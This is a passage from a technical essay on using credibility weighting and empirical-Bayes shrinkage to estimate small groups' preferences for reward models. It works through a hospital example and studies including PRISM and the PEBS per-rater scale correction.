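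*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If each change was a full reversal and not a move to a tie, the noise variance is 0.16. Nurses who were as consistent as these people and split 60–40 on a pair would have a total variance of 0.24, so inconsistency would account for two-thirds of their apparent disagreement. Ten people are too few to estimate the noise precisely, but it is clearly large.

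How much of the disagreement between annotators is stable, rather than noise, depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, none of their ratings moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so most of their disagreement was probably stable.

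Few researchers collect the data needed to check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported whether annotators agreed with themselves over time. Another approach is to assume an error model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) does this to separate the answers a rater would consistently accept from rating errors, but it assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate.

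AI judges are inconsistent too when asked the same question again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that this noise accounts for 44.7% of the variance in their scores. Different AI models also disagree. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, differences between the texts account for only 34.4% of the variance in scores on average. The rest comes from some providers scoring higher or lower overall and from models scoring particular texts differently.

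The hospital needs this separation to decide what to collect next. Asking the same nurses again averages out their inconsistency, but only labels from more nurses will average out their disagreements. The hospital can estimate its nurses' overall rate without the separation, because σ² includes both inconsistency and differences between pairs.

### What PRISM shows

Most preference datasets don't allow any of these calculations because they don't record who gave each label. PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), is an exception. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including representative samples of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider scored from 1 to 100.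 Participants wrote their own messages, but the instructions steered some conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, and found that the ranking depended on which people were sampled, what they talked about, and where they came from. With 100 people drawn at random, the top ten models were hard to separate. One model did well on controversial topics and poorly in open conversation. Among participants in Asia, one model fell seven places relative to its overall rank, and among those in Africa another rose seven.

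Some of this variation is sampling noise, and some arises because people asked about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had sent the same message, such as a question about whether God exists. In the American sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. This suggests that no model would suit everyone, but inconsistent ratings and answers of uneven quality would also lower that figure. PRISM concentrates on subjects where people are likely to disagree, so the variation in its data is probably a poor guide to what nurses think about the length of clinical answers.

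### Whether the labels record preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that before anyone estimates how preferences differ, they should check that the labels record preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research, which has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

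In 44 cases in PRISM, the same person rated an identical answer more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The cases show that ratings can fail to reflect a stable preference, but not how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for large differences. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the answer.

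The estimates of how common inconsistency is are harder to interpret. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM received scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, and people may reasonably give different scores to different answers. In a check of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 55%, but the same problem may well affect that figure.

The evidence on wording is more worrying for anyone estimating variances. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7 out of 100, although the researchers judged that they differed only in phrasing. Adding more raters would not remove this gap, because it is a bias rather than noise. Two other pairs with equivalent wording showed almost no average difference.

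The Bradley–Terry model, a random choice model, can represent inconsistent choices as weak preferences. Someone who picks A over B three times in four, for example, has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they point out that the model cannot distinguish between weak preferences, random answers and reactions to wording. Retesting can also miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both would pass a retest, and the variance estimate would count their different readings of the question as different preferences.

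They recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and say that 15 to 20 repeats are needed to judge one annotator's reliability. For the hospital's 40 comparisons, 5–8% is only two or three repeats, which is too few to be useful. Twenty repeats spread over all the nurses would increase the work by half and measure their average self-agreement with a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish fairly settled views from random answers, but not to show much more.

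### Probabilities and rewards

So far, τ² has described how much rates differ between groups. The spread has a different size on the reward scale that a reward model uses. A small change in the reward difference changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. Around a rate of 0.60, p(1 − p) is 0.24, so a standard deviation of 0.10 in probability corresponds to about 0.10/0.24 = 0.42 in the reward difference.

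If 95% of people prefer one answer in a comparison, and groups' reward differences still have a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard deviation in probability is only about 0.02. Groups appear to agree almost completely, though their rewards differ as much as before. The credibility constant, k, rises from about 24 labels to about 120, because one more label on a lopsided comparison provides little information about the size of the reward difference. A value of k estimated on close comparisons should not be applied to lopsided ones.

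Rewards can also vary between people because some read more carefully than others. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses the longer answer 60% of the time has a reward difference of 0.41, and someone who chooses it 69% of the time has a reward difference of 0.80. They might like length equally, but the second person might read more carefully. This makes it hard to interpret the finding in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* that variance between annotators exceeded variance between pairs in 12 of 18 cases. Those variances are on the reward scale, so the hospital could not put them directly into a formula that uses 0.23 as the noise variance.

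*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers alone cannot identify the full distribution of preferences among annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Credibility theory needs only a mean and a variance, not the full distribution.

### Separating shared and personal rewards

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for differences between people in the rewards themselves. They start from an existing reward model, which represents each prompt and answer as a list of 4,096 numbers, e. Their method learns a small set of directions V in that space and gives user u the reward

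r = eᵀV(w + δ), where w is the same for everyone and δ is user u's personal deviation

Training penalises large individual deviations δ, which pulls each person's estimated preferences towards the population's, much as a normal prior would. Setting every δ to zero leaves only the shared part, so comparing accuracy with and without the deviations shows how much they help predict people's choices.

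Adding personal deviations to the shared part of the model didn't improve predictions. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The new model, with both parts, predicted about 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal deviations did not detectably change accuracy (−0.0007 ± 0.0019). Dropping the penalty didn't make the deviations useful, and neither did keeping only people with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 people who were not in the training data, the shared part alone was right 66.6% of the time. Adding a deviation learned from five comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and with 50 comparisons it was 66.1%. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

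Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could detect personal preferences when they exist. With artificial users who had strongly conflicting tastes, each user's own direction was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. They also planted opposite preferences for two groups in PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can detect large differences with the amount of data available. As they acknowledge, it could still miss weaker preferences, or ones that don't correspond to a direction in this reward model's representation.

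Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of heterogeneity, because it improves only when a prediction changes from one answer to the other. In the length example, where τ is 0.10 and the average rate is 0.60, most groups prefer the longer answer, so knowing every group's true rate exactly would raise accuracy only from 60% to 61.7%. With τ at 0.05, the gain would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to distinguish from the variation between runs in Eldagla and colleagues' experiment. But a τ of 0.05 would give the nurses' 40 comparisons a weight of 0.30.

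## What the optimal weight implies

With k at 23, the hospital can calculate the nurses' estimate, as well as the value of another thousand borrowed labels or another ten labels from the nurses.

### The ceiling on borrowed data

Like the beta prior, the population average has the same effect on the nurses' estimate as k = 23 extra direct labels. Its mean squared error as an estimate of one group's true rate is τ², or 0.01, the same as that of an average of 23 direct labels (0.23/23). Further borrowed labels would make the population average more precise but would not reduce the gap between it and the nurses' true rate.

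Statisticians call the number of direct labels that would carry as much information as a borrowed set its effective sample size. Mariani, Golchi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing*, give a formula for clinical trials that borrow from earlier ones. In the notation used here it is

effective sample size = σ² / (τ² + v), where v is the variance of the estimated population average

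As v falls to zero, the effective sample size rises to k = σ²/τ². So if 4,000 borrowed labels estimate the average almost exactly, each is worth about 0.006 of a direct label (23/4,000). Pooling counts each one as a full label, which is about 170 times its worth. In a set as large as HelpSteer3-Preference, a borrowed label would be worth about 0.0006 of a direct label.

How close the hospital gets to the ceiling depends on how many groups the labels come from.

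| Source of the 4,000 borrowed labels | Effective sample size | Worth of one borrowed label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 groups with 20 labels each | 22.8 | 0.0057 |
| 10 groups with 400 each | 20.8 | 0.0052 |
| 2 groups with 2,000 each | 15.3 | 0.0038 |
| 1 group with 4,000 | 11.5 | 0.0029 |

With a single borrowed group, the hospital knows that group's rate but not the population average. The other group may be above the average and the nurses below it. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add, and the squared gap between the groups averages 2τ², or 0.02. This halves the ceiling to k/2, or 11.5. Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, derive the weight on direct data in this case:

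Z = (σ²/N + 2τ²) / (σ²/n + σ²/N + 2τ²)

For the nurses it is 0.78, which gives an estimate of 0.44 instead of 0.47.

In an earlier paper, *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*, Röver and Friede (2018) show that shrinkage with one borrowed source is equivalent to raising the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power between 0 and 1. That power is k/(k + 2N), and it acts as a weight on each borrowed label. A single borrowed label counts for 0.92 of a direct one. Forty together count for 8.9 direct labels, more than three-quarters of the most the source could ever supply.

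Real trials show the same ceiling. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) examines a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. Eight earlier trials had given placebos to 513 patients, with response rates from 12% to 37%. Because the rates varied so much, those patients were worth only about 36 new ones. That was still enough for the investigators to put just 6 patients on the placebo and 24 on the drug.

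Their second example is a trial of a cancer drug in 179 patients with ten types of sarcoma. Under a model that treated the types as exchangeable, the effective sample size was 54 for the type with 2 patients and 78 for a type with 28. Borrowing added a similar amount to every type, the equivalent of 44 to 53 patients beyond its own, which is far less than the 150 or more patients each type was borrowing from.

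To raise the limit on what borrowed data is worth, the hospital needs to borrow from groups that are more alike. If it borrowed only from groups whose true rates had a standard deviation of 0.05, k would be 95, and a well-measured average of those groups would be worth 95 direct labels. A thousand labels from such groups would be more useful than a million from the original mixture.

Mariani and colleagues also use the ceiling in reverse, choosing the largest effective sample size they would accept and calculating the τ² that produces it. They propose setting that maximum to the current trial's own sample size, so that borrowed data never outweighs direct data. For the nurses, that means a k of 40 and a τ² of about 0.006. This would help a hospital that has only one borrowed source and so has to assume a value for τ² anyway. But k would then grow with n, so a well-measured borrowed average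 would keep half the weight even after the nurses had made thousands of comparisons. Mariani and colleagues avoid this by also discounting earlier studies, more heavily when those studies disagree with the new data and as the new data accumulates.

Röver and Friede conclude in a 2020 paper that fears of external data overwhelming a small study are largely unwarranted. They combine a study of 25 people (the equivalent of direct feedback) with one of 400 (the equivalent of borrowed data). Pooling would give the small study a weight of 6%. With a prior that allowed for moderate heterogeneity, its weight was at least 29%, even when the two results agreed exactly, and 63% when they were far apart. Their conclusion seems right if the analyst allows for heterogeneity, but a prior that puts heterogeneity close to zero would bring the minimum down towards 6%.

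### The value of one more direct label

Putting the best Z into the mean squared error gives the variance that remains after n direct labels:

remaining variance = τ² × k / (n + k)

The variance is 0.01 with no comparisons from the nurses, 0.005 with 23, 0.0037 with 40 and 0.0019 with 100. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 207. The first comparison reduces the variance by 0.00042, about seven times as much as the 41st (0.00006) and 28 times as much as the 101st (0.000015).

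In *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, Mahler (1986) points out that the reciprocals of the two sources' variances add up to the reciprocal of the combined variance. Combining them can therefore at most halve the error of the better source, and only when the two are equally good. Borrowing reduces the nurses' error by 37% at 40 comparisons, but would reduce it by only 5% at 400.

Each additional label from a group reduces variance by less than the one before, which is a reason to spread a labelling budget widely. Suppose a hospital group has ten wards with separate preferences and can afford 400 comparisons. With 40 per ward, the average remaining variance is 0.0037. With 100 each for four wards and none for the rest, it is 0.0067. Spreading also helps when the budget is very small. Four comparisons per ward would be almost useless on their own, with a variance of 0.0575, but combining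 them with the population average lowers the remaining variance from 0.01 to 0.0085.

An even split is best only if all the wards matter equally and are equally easy to reach. If errors on one ward matter four times as much, the best plan makes n + k twice as large there. With 80 comparisons to divide between that ward and an ordinary one, the more important ward would get 61 and the ordinary one 19. If recruiting people in a new ward takes as much effort as c comparisons, and there are more wards than the hospital can cover, the best number of comparisons per ward is √(kc), or about 15 when c = 10.

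The number of nurses making the comparisons also matters. With the earlier correlation of 0.1 between two labels from the same nurse, unlimited labels from four nurses would be no more informative than one label each from 40 nurses.

### Targets far from the average

These variances are averages over all the groups the nurses might have been. For a single target whose true rate is a distance δ from the population average, shrinkage changes the mean squared error from σ²/n to Z²σ²/n + (1 − Z)²δ². The target loses when

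(1 − Z)²δ² > (1 − Z²)σ²/n

Dividing by (1 − Z)² and substituting the formula for Z gives

δ² > 2τ² + σ²/n

With 40 comparisons, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.00575, so the break-even distance is about 0.16. Groups with true rates below 0.44 or above 0.76 would do better with their own average. If true rates are normally distributed, that is about 11% of groups. Compared with using the group's own average, the optimal weight reduces the error by 60% for a group at 0.60, but increases it by a third for a group at 0.40 and makes it two and a half times as large for one at 0.30. The hospital can't tell whether its nurses' true rate is beyond the break-even distance. Their observed rate is, but given the beta prior there is only about a 30% chance that their true rate is too.

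A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same pattern. Nine of its ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine, but raised the error for the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that unusual targets also make shrinkage less useful for the other targets. They increase the observed spread, which lowers the estimated weight on borrowed data for all targets.

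Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, illustrate the trade with quality scores for heart surgery at ten New York hospitals. The James–Stein method moves every score 69% of the way to the state average, so the top hospital's score falls from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total error falls from 10 to 4.5. They ask whether hospital administrators would agree to trade errors at one hospital for errors at another on equal terms. If some errors matter much more than others, the method may no longer guarantee a lower total.

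A minority with distinctive preferences is at risk because it is far from the average and may also have supplied few labels, which lowers its Z. Suppose a group chooses the longer answer 30% of the time and has made only 10 comparisons. Its estimate will average 0.51, so the reward model will tend to predict a slight preference for longer answers in a group that clearly prefers shorter ones. With 40 comparisons, the estimate averages 0.41. Bringing that average within 0.05 of the true 0.30 would take 115 comparisons, or 5k. Splitting the labelling budget evenly among groups gives the lowest average error, but a developer who wants to protect such minorities should collect more labels from them.

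Another way to protect unusual groups is to change the shape of the prior. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) discuss Roberto Clemente, a baseball player whose batting average the standard method shrank too far. They object that a normal prior moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the overall average. Increasing the prior variance doesn't solve this, because it also reduces shrinkage for ordinary players. They recommend priors with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability. With a Cauchy prior, the influence of the overall average fades as an observation moves away from it.

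If we treat label noise as normal, a Cauchy prior with the same quartiles as the normal prior would give the nurses an estimate of 0.46 instead of 0.47. A group that chose the longer answer in only 8 of 40 comparisons would get 0.23 instead of 0.35. So heavy tails help groups that are clearly exceptional, but 40 comparisons aren't enough to show that the nurses are one of them. Allowing for exceptional groups also reduces borrowing. When Neuenschwander and colleagues allowed a 50% prior chance that each sarcoma type was unrelated to the others, the information added by borrowing fell from the equivalent of 44–53 patients to 11–22.

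### Shrinking towards a subgroup

Shrinking towards the average for clinical staff, 0.45 in the earlier example, can also change k. Suppose half of τ² comes from differences between kinds of people, such as clinical staff and the general public, and half from differences between groups of the same kind. The heterogeneity among clinical staff is then 0.005, so k doubles to 46 and the nurses' estimate becomes 0.43. The mean squared error, averaged over clinical groups, falls from 0.0037 to 0.0027. Shrinkage no longer increases the error for a group that is unusual only because it is clinical.

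A smaller subgroup has a noisier average. If each clinical group has made 20 comparisons, the average over g of them has a variance of (0.005 + 0.0115)/g. With three groups, this variance plus the remaining heterogeneity is 0.0105, which is worse than the 0.01 for the overall average. With four groups, the total is 0.0091, so the subgroup's average is the better guide. Narrower categories, such as night-shift nurses in children's wards, will often contain fewer than four groups.

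The hospital can also shrink the clinical average towards the overall average with the same kind of formula. With four clinical groups, the clinical average would get a weight of 0.55. This is better than relying on either average alone, but the hospital now has to estimate how much different kinds of people vary, and it may have only a handful of kinds to estimate this from.

Defining subgroups by more characteristics also has a drawback. Morris and Lysy show that, in the version of the James–Stein method that shrinks estimates towards a prediction from known characteristics, each fitted coefficient reduces the shrinkage the data can justify. With ten groups and eight coefficients, the method does not shrink the estimates at all.

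### When k is wrong

The hospital will never know k exactly, so it matters how much an error costs. The mean squared error is a parabola in Z, and near the bottom of a parabola a small step makes little difference. If the hospital uses a weight that is off by ΔZ, Mahler shows that

relative increase in error = (ΔZ)² / [Z(1 − Z)]

If it uses T times the true k, this becomes r(T − 1)²/(T + r)², where r is n divided by the true k. The maximum is (T − 1)²/(4T), which occurs when r equals T. That is 12.5% if k is off by a factor of two in either direction, and just over 200% if it is off by a factor of ten. The table shows the results for the nurses' 40 comparisons if the true k is 23.

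| k used | Z | Estimate | Mean squared error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.0052 | 42% |
| 11.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.0040 | 9% |
| 23 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.0037 | none |
| 46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.0041 | 12% |
| 230 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.0074 | 102% |

A k ten times too small still gives a better estimate than the direct labels alone, whose error is 0.0058, but a k ten times too large gives a worse one. Here, any k above about 108 is worse than ignoring the borrowed data. With only 10 comparisons, k can also be too small, and a value below 6.5 would be worse than ignoring the nurses.

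Mahler concludes that an error of a factor of two in k is acceptable for many practical purposes. But k depends on the square of τ, the standard deviation between groups, so an error of a factor of two in τ changes k by a factor of about four, which can raise the mean squared error by as much as 56%. Whether the hospital can estimate k more accurately than this depends on how many groups it has. With 50 groups of 20 comparisons, the nurses' weight falls between 0.37 and 0.75 nine times out of ten, and the mean squared error rises by about 30% at the lower limit and 6% at the upper. With 500 groups, the increase is about 1%.

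The older square-root rule, which gives full weight to n₀ observations, performs surprisingly well by this measure. Mahler finds that if n₀ is about 8k, the rule never increases the error by more than 12.5%. For the nurses, n₀ would be 184, which would give their feedback a weight of 0.47. But if n₀ comes from a tolerance chosen for other reasons, it will match 8k only by luck.

Even so, doubling k is enough to reverse the predicted preference. This does little harm if the nurses' true rate is close to one half, because they then hardly prefer one answer to the other. It does more harm if they are an unusual group. With a true rate of 0.40, doubling k would raise their mean squared error by 66%. Mahler's figure of 12% is lower because it is an average over all groups.

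## Correcting each rater's use of the scale with few ratings

So far the hospital has shrunk a single number, the rate at which its nurses choose the longer answer. Many datasets record ratings instead of choices, and people differ both in what they like and in how they use a rating scale. In PRISM, participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number behind it, so one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings.

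Raj's PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, June 2026) applies credibility weights to this problem. It leaves the reward model unchanged and estimates how each rater converts rewards into ratings.

### A line for each rater

PEBS assumes that each rater's scores follow a straight line:

rating = slope × reward + offset + noise

The offset measures how generous the rater is. The slope is how many points the rating rises for each extra unit of reward.

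Raj first fits a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares, measuring rewards from that rater's own average. The method of moments gives one τ² for the slopes and another for the offsets. Each rater then gets one weight for the slope and another for the offset:

Z = τ² / (τ² + V), where V is the noise variance of that rater's fitted slope or offset

These weights shrink the rater's own slope and offset towards the population's.

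In PRISM, the estimated standard deviations are 10.8 points for the offsets, 5.1 points per unit of reward for the slopes, and 23.5 points for the noise in a single rating. For the offset, V is the noise variance divided by the number of ratings, so the credibility constant k is 23.5²/10.8², or about 4.8 ratings. For the slope, V also depends on the variance of the rewards, and if that variance is 1, k is about 21. A handful of ratings is therefore enough to learn something about a rater's offset, but not much about the slope.

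Suppose a nurse has rated six answers. Her average rating is 58, where the common line predicts 70, and her slope is 4, compared with 10 for the population. PEBS gives her average a weight of 0.56 and her slope a weight of 0.22, with the remaining weight going to the population values. This moves her average to 63.3 and her slope to 8.7. For an answer one unit better than the average answer she rated, PEBS predicts a rating of 72, while the common line predicts 80 and her own line predicts 62.

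Actuaries had trouble with this kind of model until they measured the offset at the middle of the data. *Credibility in the Regression Case Revisited* (Bühlmann and Gisler, 1997) gives the example of a client whose five yearly figures follow a line with a slope of 7, in a population with an average slope of 10. If the offset is measured at year zero, and slopes and offsets are assumed to be uncorrelated between clients, the credibility estimate of the client's slope is 3.7, which is lower than both. If the offset is measured at the middle year, the estimate is 8.8, and the slope and offset each get an ordinary credibility weight.

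Raj's centring has the same benefit. But Bühlmann and Gisler recommend using the centre of everyone's data, because individual centres differ. With separate centres, a rater who happened to see better answers will have a higher offset and look generous.

### The test on PRISM

Raj trained a reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from PRISM and tested PEBS on 1,394 people who had given between 6 and 144 ratings each. Raj used five-fold cross-validation, splitting each person's ratings into five parts and predicting each part with lines fitted to the other four. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in points on the 100-point scale.

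| Method | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One common line | 25.52 | none |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| Shrunken slopes, common offset | 25.33 | 0.7% |
| Shrunken offsets, common slope | 23.62 | 7.5% |
| Shrunken slopes and offsets (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each rater. Shrinkage lowers the error by only another 0.40 points, which is unsurprising given that the average participant gave more than 45 ratings. Even with PEBS, a typical prediction is more than 23 points off, because most of the error comes from noise and from qualities of the answers that the reward model doesn't capture.

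Random folds probably make the task somewhat too easy. Participants rated several answers in the same conversation, so a method could use the rating of one answer to predict the rating of another. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. Fitting on the earliest 80% of ratings and testing on the latest 20% gave a reduction of 7.55%. Raters' lines therefore seem fairly stable, at least over the month in which the PRISM researchers collected their data.

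The method also has to estimate τ², but with this many raters that adds very little error. In Raj's simulations, the mean squared error of the estimated slopes was about 0.2% higher than if τ² had been known, compared with about 4% higher with 100 raters.

Raj also tested how many ratings a new person must give. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while PEBS beat it from five ratings. But at around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the common line, so Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five. Raj attributes the worse result to the trade-off between bias and variance, but a correctly set weight already balances the two and should never do worse, on average, than a weight of zero. With k at 4.8, three ratings should have reduced the error by about 3%. That PEBS did worse instead suggests that the estimated variances, or the straight-line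 model itself, are unreliable for people with very few ratings.

Compared with the common line, PEBS improved predictions for 1,002 people (71.9%) and made them worse for 392 (28.1%). The people with worse predictions are more likely to be close to the average, because their own noisy ratings pull the estimate away from a common line that already suited them. Raj instead describes the losses as the usual cost of shrinkage for rare, extreme raters, but the common line fits those raters worst, so moving part of the way towards their own line should usually help them. For someone with 40 ratings, PEBS should do worse than the common offset if the person's true offset is within about 3.3 points of it. If offsets are normally distributed, that covers 24% of raters, close to the observed 28.1%.

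Unusual raters do worse than they would with their own separate lines, as in the earlier calculation of the break-even distance. The 28.1% does not measure that loss, so a developer worried about minorities would need to make that comparison separately. Raj recommends auditing minority raters where the extremes matter for a decision.

### Why the rankings stay the same

If answer A has a higher reward than answer B, multiplying both rewards by the same positive slope and adding the same offset leaves A ahead. PEBS therefore predicts the same winner as the common line in every comparison by one rater. Raj proves this and reports a pair accuracy of 0.6834 for both methods. (A negative slope would reverse all of a rater's rankings, so the result requires positive slopes.)

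The table shows that most of the reduction in error comes from the offset. That part of the gain doesn't depend on the reward model. Scrambling the rewards wouldn't remove it, because a person's average rating helps predict their next rating whatever the answers were. Only the gain from the slope requires informative rewards.

The offset also cancels when one rater compares two answers, because the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Raj argues that the value of PEBS lies in measures that depend on the size of the predictions, including rating error and the Bradley–Terry loss. For comparisons by a single rater, PEBS can improve that loss only through the slope. Correcting the slope alone reduced rating error by 0.74%.

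Correcting for the nurse's shrunken slope of 8.7 would make little difference. Suppose ten rating points correspond to one unit of reward in the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer is a unit better than another, the common slope of 10 gives a probability of 0.73 that she prefers it, and her shrunken slope gives 0.70. Even if 0.70 is exactly right, the correction lowers the expected loss by only about 0.3%. The correction would help more for raters whose slopes are further from the common one.

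PEBS cannot solve the hospital's original problem. Its reward model has learned from borrowed data to give longer answers a bonus of 0.41. A small positive slope could shrink that bonus and bring the predicted rate down from 0.60 towards 0.50, but never below it. To predict the nurses' observed rate of 0.40, or even the credibility estimate of 0.47, the reward model would have to score the shorter answer higher.

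Corrections to AI judges have the same limitation. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 ways of adjusting four AI judges' five-point ratings to match human ones. Fourteen methods significantly improved on the raw ratings, but the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, even though some of the methods could in principle have changed the order of the answers.

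More labels don't help either once the line is well estimated. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) fits an offset and a slope to correct an artificially distorted judge, using GPT-4's scores in place of human ratings. A hundred paired scores reduced the average error from 0.71 points to no more than 0.08. The straight-line correction stopped improving after roughly 30 to 50 pairs, and its correlation with GPT-4's scores was the same with 100 pairs as with 1,500. A more flexible model kept improving with more pairs because the distortion was partly curved.

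An AI judge can be accurate on average and still provide almost no information. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), calibrating AI judges against workers' ratings reduced their average bias to 0.003 or less. But the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, and a constant with no input from any judge had a similarly small average error. Likewise, gains in PEBS that come from the offset alone improve the predicted ratings without making the reward model any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

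### When the offset matters

Offsets affect rankings when different people rate different answers. If a strict nurse gives one answer 55 and a generous nurse gives another 65, the first answer may be better. A developer who turns such ratings into preference pairs without correcting for generosity will reverse some of them. Offsets also matter if a system withholds answers when the user's predicted rating is below a threshold.

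Academic conferences have the same problem, since each reviewer reads only a few papers. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, object that correcting scores with an offset and a slope is too simple, because a reviewer's scale may be stretched in some places and compressed in others. They also doubt that a few scores per reviewer are enough to estimate the corrections. Shrinkage deals with the shortage of scores but not with an uneven scale. John Langford, a programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

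Wang and Shah show that uncorrected scores can still be useful. Suppose two reviewers, assigned at random, each score one of two papers, and we know only that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. A rule that picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores always does better than a coin toss, whatever the reviewers' scales. No deterministic rule can guarantee this. The advantage may be very small, but it means that keeping only each reviewer's ranking loses some information.

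The meaning of an offset is also unclear. A nurse who gives low ratings may use the slider strictly or may think the answers are poor, and it is impossible to tell which from her ratings alone. Removing the offset makes sense in the first case but discards her opinion in the second. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their harm ratings, the average ratings shifted by 13.2 points and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters can therefore have a systematic offset too, and PEBS would treat it as a personal use of the scale.

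### Forecasting the gain

Raj provides a formula that predicts from a short pilot whether PEBS is worth using. For the offset, shrinkage removes a share Z of the common line's average squared error, τ². The slope contributes in the same way, multiplied by the variance of the rewards:

expected fall in mean squared error = average over raters of [Z(offset) × τ²(offset) + Z(slope) × τ²(slope) × variance of rewards]

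| Dataset | Predicted reduction in error | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8.43% | 8.58% |
| PluriHarms | 8.81% | 8.64% |
| OASST2, by author | 8.37% | 8.33% |
| SHP, by discussion forum | 8.00% | 8.00% |
| MultiPref | 17.96% | 0.47% |

The forecast for SHP is less impressive than it looks because, as Raj points out, SHP's 18 forums have so much data that Z is almost 1 and shrinkage has practically no effect.

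The formula failed badly on MultiPref, where annotators used a five-point scale to indicate which of two answers they preferred. Raj attributes this to the ratings being ordinal, meaning ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced, which violates the assumption that differences and noise are normally distributed. But the credibility weight depends only on means and variances, so non-normality alone should not cause such a large error. The estimated variances were probably wrong too. A rating that compares two answers also leaves little room for a personal offset, and personal offsets accounted for most of the gain on PRISM.

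Raj suggests other distributions for ordinal data. The Rasch model, from educational testing, is another option. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to hate-speech ratings, the log-odds of choosing one category over the one below it are

hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the category

Severity acts as an offset, and separate thresholds allow unequal steps between categories. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to ratings by nine language models and found that the thresholds were out of order for questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The language models agreed well with one another on the violence question, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. Severity cancels when one rater compares two comments, so this model can't change a rater's rankings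 either.

In Raj's main test on PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, but shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes increased the error. The formula adds two terms that can't be negative, so each correction should have helped on its own. The forecast of the total was accurate, but the model behind it doesn't explain how the two corrections combined.

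### Other base models and P-GenRM

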